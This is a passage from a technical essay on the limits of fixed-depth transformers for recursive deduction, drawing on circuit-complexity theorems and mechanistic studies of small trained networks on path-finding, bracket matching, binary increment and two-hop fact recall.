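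But no single limit on proof depth covers all Horn problems. A chain of 50 propositions that starts from one fact has a proof depth of 49, and longer chains have greater depths. A 48-layer transformer that used one layer for each round would be one layer short. It might use a quicker method, but under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no fixed-depth transformer can solve every Horn problem in a single pass.

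First-order logic is harder. It adds individuals, properties and relations, and the words "every" and "some". Given just two statements, that 0 is a number and that if x is a number then so is x + 1, a forward chainer never stops, because each round adds a new number. Chen and Flum (2014), in *On the complexity of Gödel's proof predicate*, state that no computable bound exists on the length of the shortest proofs of valid sentences, which are sentences true in every model. No algorithm can therefore calculate, for every sentence, how long a search for its proof could need to be.

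The reason is that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to determine, for every program, whether it eventually stops. The lecture slides *Undecidability* show how to turn any program for a register machine, a simple idealised computer, into a first-order formula that is valid exactly when the program halts. Suppose someone could compute a limit on proof length from the formula. They could then write out the finitely many possible proofs up to that length and check whether any of them proves the formula. The program would halt if one did and run forever otherwise. This would solve the halting problem, so no one can compute such a limit.

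A theorem prover for first-order logic must therefore be able to keep searching. If a formula is valid, a systematic search will find a proof, because complete proof systems exist for first-order logic. If the formula is not valid, the search may never end, and no general method can determine when to stop. This search is like the unlimited search that separates the general recursive functions from the primitive recursive ones.

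### Three ways to be right without a derivation

The four tests for recursion also apply to deduction if we treat a derivation's intermediate propositions as the intermediate steps and modus ponens as the reused rule. Forward chaining passes all four on Horn problems. The other systems below can all correctly answer some questions about what follows from a set of premises.

| System | Right results | Real intermediate steps | One rule reused | Extension |
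|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward chaining | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Classifier that counts rules | Better than chance | No | No | No |
| Memorised theorem | For that theorem | No | No | No |
| Truth-table evaluator | Yes | No | No | Yes |

The classifier is based on a finding in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* by Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022; not the Zhang, Tigges and colleagues who studied structural recursion). They generated random Horn problems with 5 to 30 propositions and up to four times as many rules, and used forward chaining to label each query as provable or not. Among problems with more than 40 rules, well over half the queries were provable. A program that only counts the rules, answering "yes" above 40 and "no" otherwise, would therefore beat chance.

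This clue is hard to avoid because adding a fact or a rule to a problem never makes a provable proposition unprovable. For a given set of propositions and facts, problems with more rules therefore tend to have more provable queries. Vompa and Tammet measured a correlation of 0.277 between the number of rules and provability in data of this kind. They reduced it to 0.019 by adding altered copies of problems that looked nearly the same but had the opposite answer. The classifier's answer does not depend on the query, so on the five-rule example it answers "no" every time, which is right for F and G but wrong for A.

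Recalling a memorised theorem also falls short of open-ended deduction, but for a different reason. Fermat's Last Theorem follows from the basic axioms of arithmetic, but Boghossian argues that no ordinary person could infer it directly from them, because without a proof they could not see that it follows. He allows that we could imagine a creature wired to make that inference in one step. A language model trained on thousands of texts that state the theorem may be in a similar position. It correctly says that the theorem is true, but more time would not let it prove a new one.

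Reasoning can still count as deduction when it relies on stored results. A mathematician working through a long proof relies on memory or paper for the earlier steps, and forward chaining keeps a list of what it has derived. Boghossian follows the philosopher Tyler Burge in holding that such memory merely preserves the results of earlier reasoning and adds nothing to the case for the conclusion. The creature with the wired-in theorem differs from the mathematician because it never went through any steps whose results could be preserved.

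The truth-table evaluator is the most capable of the three. It lists every model, discards those that make a fact or a rule false, and answers "yes" if the query is true in all that remain. The seven propositions of the worked example have 128 models, of which three remain. A, B, C, D and E are true in all three, so A follows, but F is true in only two, so it does not follow. The evaluator repeats one operation, checking a model, but no check uses the result of another. It correctly decides what follows without deriving anything, so it never establishes B in order to reach A.

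Checking models also involves very few steps that must happen in sequence. A machine with enough processors could check all the models at once, and a chain of 25 rules would take it no longer than 25 separate rules that all start from A. But it would need a huge number of processors, because each added proposition doubles the number of models, and 30 propositions have more than a billion.

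## What a fixed number of layers can and cannot compute

The truth-table evaluator saves time only by using a huge number of processors. In circuit complexity, researchers limit both time and hardware. They study which problems a machine can solve when the number of stages is the same for every input and the hardware grows only moderately with the input's length. A forward pass has roughly these limits, so theorems about such machines apply to it.

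### Circuits and four classes of problems

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate takes bits from the input or from earlier gates and outputs one bit. The circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. Depth corresponds roughly to running time when gates can work in parallel. Each circuit has a fixed number of input bits, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length n and ask how size and depth grow with n.

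Four classes matter here. In the first three, the number of gates can grow no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³.

| Class | What it allows | A problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | A fixed number of stages, with AND, OR and NOT gates | One round of forward chaining |
| TC0 | The same, plus gates that count | Parity: is the number of 1s odd or even? |
| NC1 | Gates with at most two inputs, and depth proportional to log n | Evaluating any Boolean formula |
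| P | Any program whose running time is at most a fixed power of n | Deciding any Horn query |

Gates in AC0 and TC0 can have any number of inputs. The counting gates of TC0, called threshold gates, output 1 if at least a set number of their inputs are 1. Logarithms here are base 2, so log n is how many times 1 must be doubled to reach n, about 10 for a thousand and 20 for a million.

Each class in the table contains the ones above it. AC0 is strictly smaller than TC0, because AC0 circuits cannot compute parity. Nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than NC1, or even that it is smaller than P.

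### The impossibility argument

The main premise of the argument against fixed-depth transformers comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022). The paper proves that TC0 circuits can simulate any fixed-depth transformer whose numbers have at most a constant multiple of log n bits of precision, where n is the length of the input. A layer mostly computes sums, products and divisions of short numbers, and threshold circuits can do each of these in a fixed number of stages. A 48-layer transformer therefore corresponds to 48 blocks of such stages in a row, however long the text is.

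A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a very simple procedure can translate every other problem in the class into it. Samuel Buss proved in 1987 that evaluating Boolean formulas is complete for NC1. Determining whether a set of Horn clauses can all be true together is complete for P. So is answering a Horn query, because C follows from a set of facts and rules exactly when adding the statement that C is false produces a contradiction.

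The last premise is that TC0 differs from NC1 and from P. If one fixed-depth transformer correctly evaluated every Boolean formula, TC0 circuits could too. With the translations, those circuits could solve every problem in NC1, so TC0 would equal NC1. By the same reasoning, a fixed-depth transformer that correctly answered every Horn query would make TC0 equal to P. If TC0 differs from both classes, neither transformer exists.

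The conclusion about deduction is safer than the one about formulas. P contains NC1, so if TC0 differs from NC1 it must also differ from P, but the reverse does not hold. A proof that TC0 equals NC1 would therefore remove the objection to evaluating formulas but not the objection to Horn queries.

### How well the premises hold up

The separations are well-supported conjectures. If TC0 were equal to P, a fixed number of parallel stages could replace every efficient program, including those that seem to need each result before computing the next. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest using transformers to look for evidence on such questions. If a network trained on a problem thought to lie outside TC0 generalised perfectly to harder cases, that would hint that the problem is in TC0 after all. The separations were still unproven in 2026. *Circuit Complexity of Hierarchical Knowledge Tracing and Implications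 for Log-Precision Transformers* (2026), which models how knowledge of prerequisites propagates through deep hierarchies of concepts, distinguishes its unconditional results from the questions that remain open for general TC0 circuits.

The assumption about precision is fairly generous. With log n bits, a number can identify any position in a text of n tokens. For the 2,048 tokens that GPT-3 accepts, this takes 11 bits. Real networks use 16 or 32 bits regardless of the text's length, so on long enough texts they have less precision than the theorem allows. David Chiang has since extended the result to numbers whose bit count grows as a power of n. Older proofs that transformers can simulate any Turing machine assumed infinite precision, and the best known of them also let the network produce output for an unlimited number of steps.

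If the precision stays constant, the argument about formulas no longer needs a conjecture. *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) shows that such networks compute only functions in AC0, even with many pause tokens, which are filler symbols such as "..." that give the network extra positions to work with. The paper lets the vectors grow slowly with the length of the text. AC0 circuits cannot compute parity, but Boolean formulas can express it. For two bits a and b, the formula is (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a), and combining such formulas in pairs gives one of moderate size for any number of bits. A fixed-depth transformer with constant precision therefore cannot evaluate every formula, because if it could, it could also compute parity.

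An earlier unconditional result assumes a simpler form of attention, called "hard" attention, in which each head copies from the single highest-scoring position instead of taking a weighted sum. Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proves that no fixed-depth transformer with hard attention can compute parity, or check whether brackets match, at every input length. For any such network, he shows how to set a small share of the input symbols so that the heads attend to them. The output then depends on only a limited number of the remaining symbols, however many there are. Flipping a remaining symbol that the output doesn't depend on still changes the parity, so the network cannot compute parity correctly. Hahn connects this to logic through nested negations, whose effect depends on whether there are an odd or even number of them.

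Hahn's assumption of hard attention matters because ordinary "soft" attention can compute parity in one layer. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) gives a construction in which attention adds up the bits and the feed-forward part determines whether the total is odd. Hahn also has results for soft attention, but they require assumptions about how smoothly the network's functions vary. He cites evidence that the most important heads in trained models often concentrate on a few positions, which makes hard attention a reasonable approximation for some purposes, though evidently not for parity.

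Merrill and Sabharwal require the circuit family to be uniform, meaning that a single program with very little memory can print the circuit for any given length. Without this condition, a family could contain an unrelated circuit for every length, with facts built into each one that no program could calculate. Such a family could even "solve" versions of the halting problem. Uniformity suits transformers because they use the same weights for short and long texts.

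The most important limitation of the theorems is that they concern inputs of unlimited length, so they do not rule out success at any particular length. There are finitely many inputs up to any maximum length, and a wide enough network could store all the answers. Storing them soon becomes impractical, since there are more than 10¹⁸ strings of 60 bits. But a network may not need to store answers if some method completes many steps in a few layers.

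### Eight hops in three rounds

Suppose a text contains nine names, A to I, and states that B comes after A, C comes after B, and so on up to I. To find the name eight places after A, one can look up the name after A, then the name after that, and so on for eight hops. Each hop after the first needs the result of the one before. If every layer could make only one hop, the problem would need eight layers.

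Pointer doubling needs only three rounds. Every name starts with a pointer to its successor, except that the name I points to itself. In each round, every name simultaneously looks up the name it points to and copies that name's pointer.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I |
| After round 1 | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | I |
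| After round 2 | E | F | G | H | I | I | I | I |
| After round 3 | I | I | I | I | I | I | I | I |

A's pointer covers one hop at first, then two, four and eight. The method makes 24 lookups, but only three of them have to happen one after another. The extra lookups would slow down a computer with a single processor, but a transformer layer works on all positions at once, so they require no extra layers.

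Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) prove in *Transformers, Parallel Computation, and Logarithmic Depth* that transformers can use this method. In their task, one hop finds the previous occurrence of a token and returns the token after it. The string "baebcabebdea" ends in "a", and the previous "a" is followed by "b", so one hop gives "b". The "b" before that one is followed by "c", so two hops give "c". A transformer needs only log₂ k layers, rounded down, plus two more to do k hops. Eight hops therefore take five layers, three of them for the doublings. They also show that the number of layers must grow in proportion to log k if the network is not too wide and a standard conjecture about parallel computing holds. The conjecture is that machines with limited memory need about log N rounds of messages to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of half the size.

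Small transformers can also learn the task. Sanford and colleagues trained them on strings of 100 tokens with up to 16 hops. Four layers were enough for four hops, five for eight and six for sixteen. A recurrent network of moderate width, however, needs at least k layers for k hops. Its loop runs forwards through the text but the hops go backwards, so the loop does not provide the repetition the task needs.

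*Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks with Information Propagation Rules* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calculates how far a chain can extend if attention moves information only between neighbouring tokens or between positions that hold a token in common. With L attention layers, the maximum number of steps lies between 2^(L−1) − 1 and (3^(L−1) − 1)/2, depending on the order of the facts. The maximum can therefore roughly triple with each added layer, instead of doubling. The lower figure equals the maximum number of hops for L layers in Sanford and colleagues' formula. For three layers, the limits are three and four steps.

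The order of the facts can change how many steps of a deduction three layers complete. In a small example, the text contains the facts A→B, B→C, C→D and D→E and ends with the starting point, A. The first layer joins the two halves of each fact. In the second layer, the final position retrieves B. If C→D comes after both B→C and D→E, its position can combine information from both in the second layer, and it then holds B, C, D and E. In the third layer, the final position matches B at that position and retrieves E, four steps from A. If the facts come in their natural order, the causal mask keeps C→D from attending to D→E, and the final position reaches only D.

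Tian and colleagues found a similar pattern in three-layer transformers they trained, which solved three-step problems perfectly but had an accuracy of 46.1% on four-step problems and 25.1% on five-step problems. Accuracy on the four-step problems was about 90% when the order was favourable and about 20% when it was not. The upper limit is idealised, since it assumes that vectors are large enough to hold everything collected and that information moves only in these ways. But no one could have predicted the difference between the two orders from the number of layers alone.

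### Changing states and nested formulas

Doubling also works when a procedure has no pointers to follow, as long as its steps can be combined before the starting value is known. For example, suppose each instruction in a list says to either "flip" a light switch or "leave" it. One can follow the instructions in order, keeping track of whether the light is on, or combine them in pairs without knowing whether it was on to begin with. Two flips are equivalent to a "leave", and a flip and a "leave" are equivalent to a flip. Repeated pairing reduces eight instructions to four, then two, then one.

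Liu and colleagues prove that this works for every finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states whose next state depends only on its current state and the next input symbol. A transformer of modest width can reproduce the machine's states on an input of length T with a number of layers proportional to log T. They call such solutions "shortcuts" because they take far fewer layers than the machine takes steps. Unlike the shortcuts introduced earlier, these are exact for every input of the given length. The network can find the state after the eighth symbol by composing rules for changing states, without computing the first seven states in turn as the machine does.

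Transformers can simulate some automata with a constant number of layers, whatever the length of the input. Whether they can depends on the algebraic structure of the automaton's transitions. For example, a constant number of layers is enough to track the full arrangement of four cups as a performer swaps them. It is not enough for five cups unless TC0 equals NC1, because the permutations of five objects can combine in ways that counters and simple memory cannot reproduce. Even when a constant number of layers is enough, the network may be impractically large, since the feed-forward width in the general construction can grow faster than exponentially with the number of states.

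The constructions by Liu and colleagues need different weights for each input length. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2025) removed this requirement with a transformer that repeats the same block of layers about log n times. If the layers may differ, as they do in an ordinary transformer, 4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5 layers are enough to determine whether an automaton accepts a string of n symbols, where the brackets now mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers are enough for strings of up to 64 symbols, and 80 layers, the number in Llama 3.1 70B, are enough for about 262,000. The paper's introduction gives 107 and 440,000, apparently because it omits the rounding.

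They also trained ordinary transformers with 6 to 24 layers on a version of the five-cup problem, using sequences of up to 1,024 moves. For each network, they recorded the longest stretch over which it stayed at least 95% accurate. Doubling this length took about 4.8 more layers, close to the four in the formula. By their fitted line, six layers are enough for about 23 moves and 24 layers for a little over 300. Width helped much less, and with six layers, doubling it added only about seven moves.

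Nested formulas yield to similar treatment. In NOT(1 AND (0 OR 1)), every level turns the value inside it into a new value. NOT flips it, while "1 AND" and "0 OR" leave it alone. In the following formula, eight levels surround a 1:

```
NOT(1 AND (0 OR NOT(1 AND NOT(0 OR NOT 1))))
```

From the outside in, the levels are flip, leave, leave, flip, leave, flip, leave, flip. Combining neighbours in pairs gives four flips, then two leaves, then one leave, so the innermost value is unchanged and the answer is 1. Evaluating from the inside out would take eight sequential steps, while this takes three and a final substitution. A level containing "0 AND" or "1 OR" would always give a constant, and constants combine with flips and leaves just as easily.

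In most formulas, both sides of an operator contain further operators, so the levels do not form a single line. One can then split the formula at an inner part G that makes up between a third and two thirds of the whole, and compute three values at the same time: the value of G, the value of the whole formula if G is 0, and its value if G is 1. The value of G then determines which of the other two to use. Each of the three tasks is at most about two thirds as large as the original and can be split again in the same way. A formula with a thousand operators needs fewer than twenty rounds of splitting, even if it has a thousand levels. This rebalances the formula into one whose depth grows with the logarithm of its size.

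A formula's nesting depth is therefore not the number of serial steps needed to evaluate it. Zhiyuan He's assumption that one layer resolves one level may describe the networks he trained, but it does not hold for transformers in general. If TC0 differs from NC1, as the impossibility argument assumes, rebalancing can't reduce the depth of every formula to a constant. Circuits of logarithmic depth can evaluate every formula, but Merrill and Sabharwal leave for future work how many transformer layers the task needs.

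### Where doubling stops helping

Doubling also works for deduction when every rule has a single premise. Such rules form a graph, with propositions as points and rules as arrows, and a query follows if a path leads to it from a fact. Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper gives a construction that finds paths in any graph with n points, using 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers. It records which pairs of points are connected by a path of length one, then of length up to two, up to four, and so on. For the chain from A to Z, this takes 28 layers, while a network that did one round of forward chaining per layer would need 25. For a chain of a thousand propositions, the construction takes 38 layers, while the round-by-round network would need 999.

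According to the same formula, 80 layers are enough for graphs with 2.1 billion points, which Merrill and Sabharwal call practically unbounded. But for a graph with n points, the construction also needs n³ filler tokens, one for each triple of points. A graph with 128 points, the limit for 32 layers, needs about two million filler tokens, and one with 2.1 billion points needs around 10²⁸. In practice, input length would become the limit long before the number of layers did.

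Rules with several premises are much harder. Suppose the rule is "if B and C, then A", and B and C each need two premises of their own. Combining these rules gives a single rule that has four premises and covers two rounds. Repeating this gives sixteen premises for four rounds, then 256 for eight. Premises may repeat, which limits the length of a rule, but several rules may lead to each premise, so the number of possible combinations can grow very quickly. This only illustrates why one method fails. The general claim depends on another unproved separation, between P and NC, the class of problems that circuits of moderate size can solve with a depth of at most some fixed power of log n. If the two differ, even a transformer whose number of layers grew as a fixed power of log n could not answer every Horn query.

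The causal mask can also prevent doubling. *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer* (Chen, Peng and Wu, 2024) proves a limit for networks with this mask without relying on any conjecture about complexity classes. The task resembles a journey with several changes, where the next station depends on both the current station and the day of travel. The text gives the timetables first and the days last. Positions in the timetables cannot attend to the days, so they cannot combine two legs into one in advance without preparing for every possible day. A small network can handle L legs with L + 1 layers but not with L, so the rule of one step per layer is nearly true here. Without the mask, a number of layers proportional to log L is enough.

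The proof applies only when the input is extremely long compared with the network's width. The number of heads in a layer, times the length of each head's vectors, times the number of bits in each entry, must be at most n to the power of 2^(−4L), where n is the input length and L is the number of layers. For a one-layer network as wide as the largest GPT-2, with 1,600 numbers of 16 bits each, n would have to exceed 10⁷⁰, and each further layer makes the required length far greater. The trade-off may begin at much shorter lengths, but the theorem does not establish that. Chen and colleagues also explain that no one has a comparable result for networks without the causal mask because it would imply a breakthrough on long-standing questions about circuits. Their theorem therefore does not apply directly to the networks of Vompa and Tammet, which have no causal mask within the problem statement.

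### What the theorems settle

If the standard conjectures hold, no single fixed-depth transformer can evaluate Boolean formulas of every size or answer Horn queries of every proof depth in one forward pass, even with the extra positions that a longer text provides. A forward pass that carries out one of these procedures must therefore fail the test of extension at some formula size or proof depth.

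Unlimited proof depth is the obstacle for fixed-depth transformers, which can handle any number of propositions and rules if proof depth is limited. One round of forward chaining takes a fixed number of parallel stages, and six rounds take six times as many, whether the problem has thirty propositions or thirty thousand. London and Kanade show that transformers with logarithmic precision and enough pause tokens can carry out any TC0 computation, so a single fixed-depth transformer can answer every Horn query that needs at most six rounds.

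The theorems also concern networks that never make a mistake. A transformer that answered 99% of some population of Horn queries correctly would not contradict them, even if the population included deep problems. The hard cases might be rare, or the network might rely on statistical clues.

Training may not find suitable weights even when they exist. London and Kanade report that two-layer transformers with a causal mask appeared unable to learn parity without pause tokens, although parity is among the simplest problems in TC0. On the five-cup problem, by contrast, training came close to the depth that theory predicts. An eight-layer trained network working on six-round problems is well within the range where theory permits success by several methods, including forward chaining, some form of doubling and a collection of special cases.

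## How a fixed number of layers imitates repeated steps

To find out which methods transformers learn, some researchers train small ones on artificial tasks and work out what each layer computes. Others choose the weights by hand to show that a method is possible. Their findings include a search that takes one step per layer and a shortcut that gives 4 as the answer to 7 + 1.

### Climbing a tree one edge at a time

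In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer Trained on a Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Task*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a six-layer transformer to find paths in trees. Each tree branches down from a root to its leaves, where the branches end, and each node has at most two nodes directly below it. The input lists the tree's edges (pairs of connected nodes), then a leaf as the goal and the root as the starting point. The network outputs the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees with 16 nodes each, it gave the complete path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

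Suppose the edges are R→P, R→Q, P→S, Q→T, Q→U and U→V, and the goal is V. The network must output Q first, but the two edges from R do not show whether to go to P or Q. Working backwards from V does, because V's parent is U, U's parent is Q, and Q's parent is R. If we read R→Q as the rule "if R, then Q", this is backward chaining. It is an easy case because no node has more than one parent, so the search never has to choose between two rules.

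The network finds Q in one forward pass:

1. Layer 1 copies the first node of each edge to the position of the second, so the position for V in the edge U→V now also holds U. It copies the goal, V, to the last position in the text.
2. In layer 2, the attention head at the last position finds the edge that ends in V and copies U from it.
3. Layer 3 does the same for U and copies Q.
4. Layer 4 does the same for Q and copies R. Because R is the starting point, Q must be the next node on the path.

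Brinkmann and colleagues call the heads that make these lookups "deduction heads". Layers 2 to 6 can each climb one edge, so the last position can cover five edges.

Probes support the account of layer 1. Before that layer, a probe on the vector at an edge's second node could recover almost nothing about the whole edge (an F1 score of 0.11, where 1 is perfect), but after it the score was 1.00. To test the climb, the researchers used causal scrubbing, a stricter method related to activation patching. If all that matters in layer 3's output is the node two edges above the goal, that output should be interchangeable between any two trees that share this node. When the researchers swapped the outputs of each layer's head between trees in this way, the network kept close to 100% of its performance for paths of up to five edges.

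For longer paths, the network also uses positions whose contents the task no longer requires, such as those of commas, as working memory. It copies other nodes of the tree into these "register tokens", and the deduction heads climb from them at the same time as they climb from the goal. The last position might then hold the path B→C→G, while a comma holds A→E→B. Because both paths contain B, the network can join them and move up to A without looking up the two edges between B and A one at a time. Pointer doubling joins stretches of a chain in every round, whereas this network first climbs one edge at a time and joins the stretches near the end.

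To test whether the network uses the stored pieces, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the vectors at the register tokens after layer 4 with vectors from another tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four edges and almost none at five, but a large effect on longer paths. For these longer paths, the network also has a way of guessing when the search has not reached far enough. Its last two layers raise the scores of the current node's children unless they are leaves. In the example, this favours U over T once the path has reached Q, but it cannot help at R, because both P and Q have children.

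The heads in layers 5 and 6 therefore climb edges on some inputs and search for leaves on others. Brinkmann and colleagues call the whole mechanism "depth-bounded" and suggest that training on next-token prediction forces the network to unroll the recursion within a single pass. Their detailed analysis covers only inputs that list the edges from the leaves up to the root. Each node also had one token for when it starts an edge and another for when it ends one, which may have made the lookups easier to learn than in ordinary text.

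A later paper, *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025), studies the same task with a one-layer transformer that writes out its steps, using longer text instead of extra layers. To give the path from root to goal, the transformer first writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it, so it must recognise the root as the point where it changes direction.

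### Brackets and a stack of limited height

Checking brackets of several types seems to require a stack. A program puts each opening bracket on the stack and, at each closing bracket, removes the top one and checks that the types match. Hahn had shown that no transformer with hard attention can check brackets at every length. *Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng and colleagues, 2021) proved that such a transformer can do it if the nesting depth has a limit D. Neither of the paper's two constructions contains an actual stack.

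The one for checking brackets has D + 1 layers. In each of the first D layers, every opening bracket attends to the nearest unmatched bracket on its right, and every closing bracket to the nearest unmatched one on its left. An opening and a closing bracket of the same type become matched, and a pair of different types produces an error. If both are opening or both are closing, nothing changes until a later layer. With round and square brackets and a depth of three, the string ([()])[] goes through these stages, where a dot stands for a matched bracket:

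```
Start           ( [ ( ) ] ) [ ]
After layer 1   ( [ . . ] ) . .
After layer 2   ( . . . . ) . .
After layer 3   . . . . . . . .
```

Layer 1 matches two pairs at once because neither depends on the other, but the outermost pair can be matched only after the two pairs inside it. Layer 4 then checks that every bracket has a partner and that no errors have occurred.

Yao and colleagues give the first D layers identical weights, so the network is a transformer version of the compiler's unrolled loop. If the same network receives ([([])]), which is four levels deep, the outer pair is still unmatched after layer 3 and the network rejects the string. The rejection is correct if the task is to accept only strings up to depth three, but the brackets do balance, and the network would accept the string if it had one more identical layer.

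Their other construction needs only two layers, whatever the value of D. It predicts which brackets may come next, so it must identify the opening bracket that would be on top of the stack. In layer 1, each position attends equally to every position so far, averaging +1 for each opening bracket and −1 for each closing one. That average is the current depth divided by the number of symbols read, and the feed-forward part converts it into a depth code. In layer 2, each position attends to the most recent opening bracket with the same depth code as its own.

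After the first four symbols of the example, the depths are 1, 2, 3 and 2. The most recent opening bracket at depth 2 is square, so the next closing bracket must be square too. A program with a stack would reach the same conclusion by adding three brackets and removing one. The network instead uses counting and lookup, at every position at once. It represents depths up to D + 1 as points on a quarter of a circle, which limits how deep the nesting can go. As D grows, the points get closer together, so deeper nesting requires greater numerical precision rather than more layers.

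Trained networks appear to do something similar. In *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?* (2020), Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang found that the second layer attended to the correct earlier bracket, and that the start symbol could mark an empty stack. According to Yao and colleagues, this pattern becomes less regular as nesting deepens, because the depth code is hard to learn.

Yao and colleagues also trained networks on strings of up to 700 symbols with eight types of bracket and at most ten levels of nesting. Networks that represented each position with a single, steadily increasing number predicted closing brackets almost perfectly on strings of 701 to 1,400 symbols. Networks that used either of two standard ways of representing positions failed on these longer strings. The longer strings had the same limit of ten levels, so the experiment did not test deeper nesting.

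### Seven plus one

The constructions by Yao and colleagues give correct answers up to their limit. Training can produce a method that does just as well in most tests but fails on some inputs, as Zhang, Tigges and colleagues found when they trained networks to add one to a binary number. These networks had two layers that processed the input and two that wrote the answer, one symbol at a time. Since such a network reads back what it has written, it could in principle use a separate pass for each recursive call.

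One version of the task writes numbers in the usual order, with the highest digit first. Adding one to 1011 (eleven) gives 1100 (twelve). Zhang, Tigges and colleagues reconstructed this method:

1. Work out how long the answer will be and where the final run of 1s begins.
2. Copy the digits that come before the last 0.
3. Write a 1 in place of that 0, followed by 0s to the end.

For 1011, the network copies the first 1, writes a 1 and then writes two 0s. Unlike the recursive procedure, it never carries a 1 from one digit to the next. The researchers inferred this by interfering with the output halfway through. If they changed digits the network had already written, it could still complete the answer correctly. If they changed the information about position just before the final run, it started writing a 1 and then 0s at the next step, wherever that was.

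The method has no correct instruction for a number made up only of 1s, because there is no 0 to replace. Adding one to 111 (seven) should give 1000 (eight), which is one digit longer than the input. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues predicted that the network would fail on such numbers, and it failed on all of them. It typically stopped one 0 too early, which for seven gives 100 (four). This mistake accounted for 91% of all its errors.

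Such numbers are rare. The largest training set ran from 1 to 131,072 and contained only 17 of them. They also need the most recursive calls for their length, so a network could score very well overall while failing at the greatest recursion depth.

With the lowest digit first, training produced a different method. The network wrote 0s up to the position it had computed for the first 1, then copied the remaining digits from the input. When the researchers changed one of the 0s to a 1 partway through, the network switched to copying at that point and copied the rest perfectly in about 93% of cases. This is closer to the recursive procedure, because an earlier output controls what happens next. But the network computed the position of the first 1 from the whole input, and this method also tended to fail at the greatest depths.

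The same researchers also tested two ways of listing the letters in a tree. Take a tree with "a" at the root, "c" below it on the left and "t" on the right, which the input represents as follows, leaving out the markers for empty branches:

```
a (c) (t)
```

A preorder traversal lists each node before its left and right branches, which gives "act". An inorder traversal lists the left branch, then the node, then the right branch, which gives "cat". Both have short recursive definitions. The trained networks could do preorder traversals of unfamiliar trees but failed completely at inorder ones. Copying the letters from left to right and ignoring the brackets gives the correct preorder traversal for every tree, and the networks' attention did focus on the letters and disregard the brackets. Zhang, Tigges and colleagues suspect that inorder traversal has no comparable shortcut without a stack.

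They then trained networks to perform only one, two or three steps of a traversal at a time. For two steps, a network could copy the root from the beginning of a bracketed section. For three steps, the network had to distinguish the root from other parent nodes, so copying no longer worked and it relied on parts of its own earlier output instead. Unlike the bracket matcher, which handles an extra step by repeating the same method, the network used a different method for three steps than for two. The group's longer paper, *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion*, reports that GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 had trouble working out such recursive rules from examples in the prompt, but those models are now several generations old.

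### Facts in the wrong layers

The path-finding network gets its facts from the prompt, where every layer can access them. Language models also rely on facts stored in their weights, and each layer has its own weights. To complete "Barack's wife was born in", a model has to retrieve two facts: that Barack's wife is Michelle and that Michelle was born in 1964. Michelle is the bridge entity that links them.

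Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, studied such two-hop questions in an invented world with 2,000 entities and 20 facts about each. They trained an eight-layer transformer on all 40,000 facts and on many two-hop combinations of them, but never used 5% of the facts in those combinations. The network fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps, but its accuracy on new combinations of the other facts was still below 10%. That accuracy became almost perfect with about 50 times as much training, a late generalisation that researchers call "grokking". When a question combined two of the facts that had never been used in combinations, however, the network showed no sign of success even after two million steps.

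Wang and colleagues used the logit lens and vector patching to trace how the trained network answered. By layer 5, the position of the first relation ("wife") held the bridge entity. The layers above combined this with the second relation ("born in") to retrieve the answer. Early in training, the bridge entity was already present but had little influence on the output, which suggests that the network had memorised the combinations.

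They explain the change by how much each method has to store. In one of their settings, the training data had 7.2 combinations for every fact that could appear in one, so memorising everything meant storing about eight items per fact. The two-stage method stores two at most, one copy of the fact in the lower layers and another in the upper ones. Training favours smaller weights, so the model gradually shifts to the method that stores less.

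This also explains the failure. A held-back fact never served as the second hop in training, so nothing caused the network to store it in the upper layers. Wang and colleagues compared this task with deciding which of two people is younger, which also needs two facts but not in order. The network looked up both ages at once in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each fact and succeeded with held-back facts too.

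Their test combined two held-back facts, which leaves open which of the two caused the failure. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, separated the cases:

| First fact | Second fact | New combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Used in training combinations | Used in training combinations | Solved |
| Held back | Used in training combinations | Solved, but later in training |
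| Used in training combinations | Held back | Not solved |
| Held back | Held back | Not solved |

Only the second fact made the difference, as the storage explanation predicts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues also suggest that learning a fact by itself does not put it in the upper layers because the lower layers can already retrieve it. If the question asks only for Michelle's birth year, the lower layers find 1964, and the upper layers just convert it into an output. The researchers found that a single matrix multiplication could almost reproduce what the upper layers did for one-hop questions, but not for two-hop questions.

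The evidence for large language models is less clear. Researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on invented facts. The models could not combine two of these facts without writing out the steps, but they could combine one with a fact learned in pretraining. This may be because the pretraining fact had appeared in so many combinations that it was available in several layers, though the experiment does not show this.

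### Whether pretrained models take the hops in order

If each hop has its own group of layers, then on a four-hop question the first bridge entity should appear in the early layers, the next one further up, and the answer last. Liu, Liu and colleagues (*Layer-Order Inversion*, 2026) looked for this order in two ordinary pretrained models, GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B. They used questions that the models answered correctly and whose component facts the models could also state. To find out what a vector contained, they copied it into a different prompt, had the model continue from there, and checked which entities appeared in the output.

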